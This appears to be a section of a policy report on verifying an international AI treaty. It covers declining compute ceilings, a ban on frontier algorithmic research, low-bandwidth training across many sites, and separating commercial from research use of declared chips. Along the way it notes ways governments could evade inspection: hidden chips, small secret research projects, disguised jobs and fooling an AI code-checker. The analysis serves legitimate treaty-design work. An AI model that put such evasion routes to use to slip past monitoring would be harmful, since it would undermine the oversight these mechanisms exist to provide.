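A treaty could hold effective compute constant by dividing its ceiling each year by the factor by which algorithms improve. If they improved threefold a year, a ceiling of 16 million would drop to 5.3 million after one year, 1.8 million after two and 590,000 after three. Chips would not wear out nearly that fast at first, so owners would have to destroy working ones. The loss to commerce would be smaller than the drop in chips, because companies could use the better algorithms too and serve the same customers with fewer chips. They could not serve many more customers, though, and demand has been growing quickly.

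The two governments would have to agree on how fast efficiency was rising without being able to observe it. If the ceiling fell threefold a year while efficiency rose sixfold, effective compute would still double every year. Each government would know its own secret methods but not its rival's, and the one with faster progress would want a schedule that assumed slow progress. Public models would give both governments a lower bound on the rate, since anyone can compare how much compute successive models needed.

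Hidden chips would also matter more as the ceiling fell. If it fell threefold each year, each country could keep 3.7 percent of its original stock after three years. A country that had hidden another 5 percent would have 8.7 percent, more than twice its limit. The schedule could not continue much further unless inspectors had become very good at finding chips.

### Limiting research

A treaty could restrict research into better algorithms instead of lowering the compute ceiling as algorithms improve. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would do both, by controlling chips and banning some AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban, but does not settle which research it should cover.

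The main difficulty is that many useful experiments are small. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had used fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the advances. About half also took fewer than about 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s running at half their peak 16-bit rate could perform in about three days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

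Larger experiments are easier to notice, and testing some of the most important ideas seems to require them. Many techniques that work in a small test fail at scale, and some of the most valuable ones help large models much more than small ones. A limit on chips alone would therefore slow some algorithmic research. Nobody outside the companies knows by how much, and researchers who have studied the question disagree.

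Scher lists 28 possible checks and says that some are not ready to use. Several have models elsewhere:

- Governments could pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
- Auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, as federal inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978.
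- An AI system could read a company's research code and report only possible violations, so that inspectors did not learn its other secrets. The inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted all its code and had not found a way to fool the system.
- Inspectors could demand entry to a suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right over one another's facilities, but no member has used it.

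These methods should work best against companies that mostly obey the law. Probably thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable models, so inspectors could interview and monitor many of them. Scher speculates that making such research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenth of the effort would reduce yearly gains from threefold to about 12 percent.

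That average could hide a dangerous imbalance. The remaining researchers might all work for one government, in a secret project with good security and a few hundred chips. Such a project would hardly show up in a chip count, yet it could raise the effective compute of all the chips that country had declared. AI systems may soon do much of the research, and copies of a model are much harder to find than people. Verifying a ban on research therefore has to rely on informants and intelligence in the case where a rival would most fear cheating.

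### Training across many sites

Better algorithms can also reduce the need to keep chips together. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every step, so a slow connection slows training. Low-bandwidth methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes.

Suppose each update is 1 terabyte, a training step takes 10 seconds, and the sites are connected at 25 gigabits per second. Sending an update then takes 320 seconds. If the sites exchanged updates after every step, their chips would be idle 97 percent of the time. Exchanging updates every 100 steps would reduce that to about 24 percent, and compressing them would reduce it further. But the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so training may need more steps in total.

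Any rule with a threshold for site size weakens as these methods improve. To counter them, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links and an external link that is fast enough for a chatbot's text but too slow for training updates. Inspectors could check this physically without seeing any code.

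A national total counts chips wherever they are, so twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each add 100,000 to it, just as one large site would. Better low-bandwidth training would make the total a more accurate guide to what the country could do, because scattered chips that once could not train a leading model together could then do so. It would also weaken the objection that concentrated chips matter more than national totals. The harder part would be finding the small sites, which satellites often miss.

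### Commerce, weapons and AI research

Suppose two countries each declare 4 million H100-equivalents and inspectors confirm both numbers. One country uses 10 percent for AI research and the rest for commercial services, while the other uses 60 percent for research. The second uses six times as many chips to develop better models, even though the totals are equal. Either country could also be using 200,000 chips, 5 percent of its stock, to design weapons or plan cyberattacks without changing its total.

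The American government already has to make this kind of distinction. Its November rule exempts recommender systems, so a data center needs a license to train a Chinese company's language model but not to rank that company's videos on the same chips. To apply the exemption, officials will have to find out what the customer is doing and notice if it changes. They can demand records and threaten to cut off future chips, but neither party to a treaty would have that power over the other's data centers.

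To tell commercial work from research, inspectors would need evidence about the computation. They could measure how much power the chips draw, but an owner who expected this could probably disguise the job. The owner could provide more convincing evidence by logging every job and letting inspectors re-run a sample to check the log. The re-runs would reveal the owner's code and data unless they happened in a data center that both governments trusted not to leak them, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".
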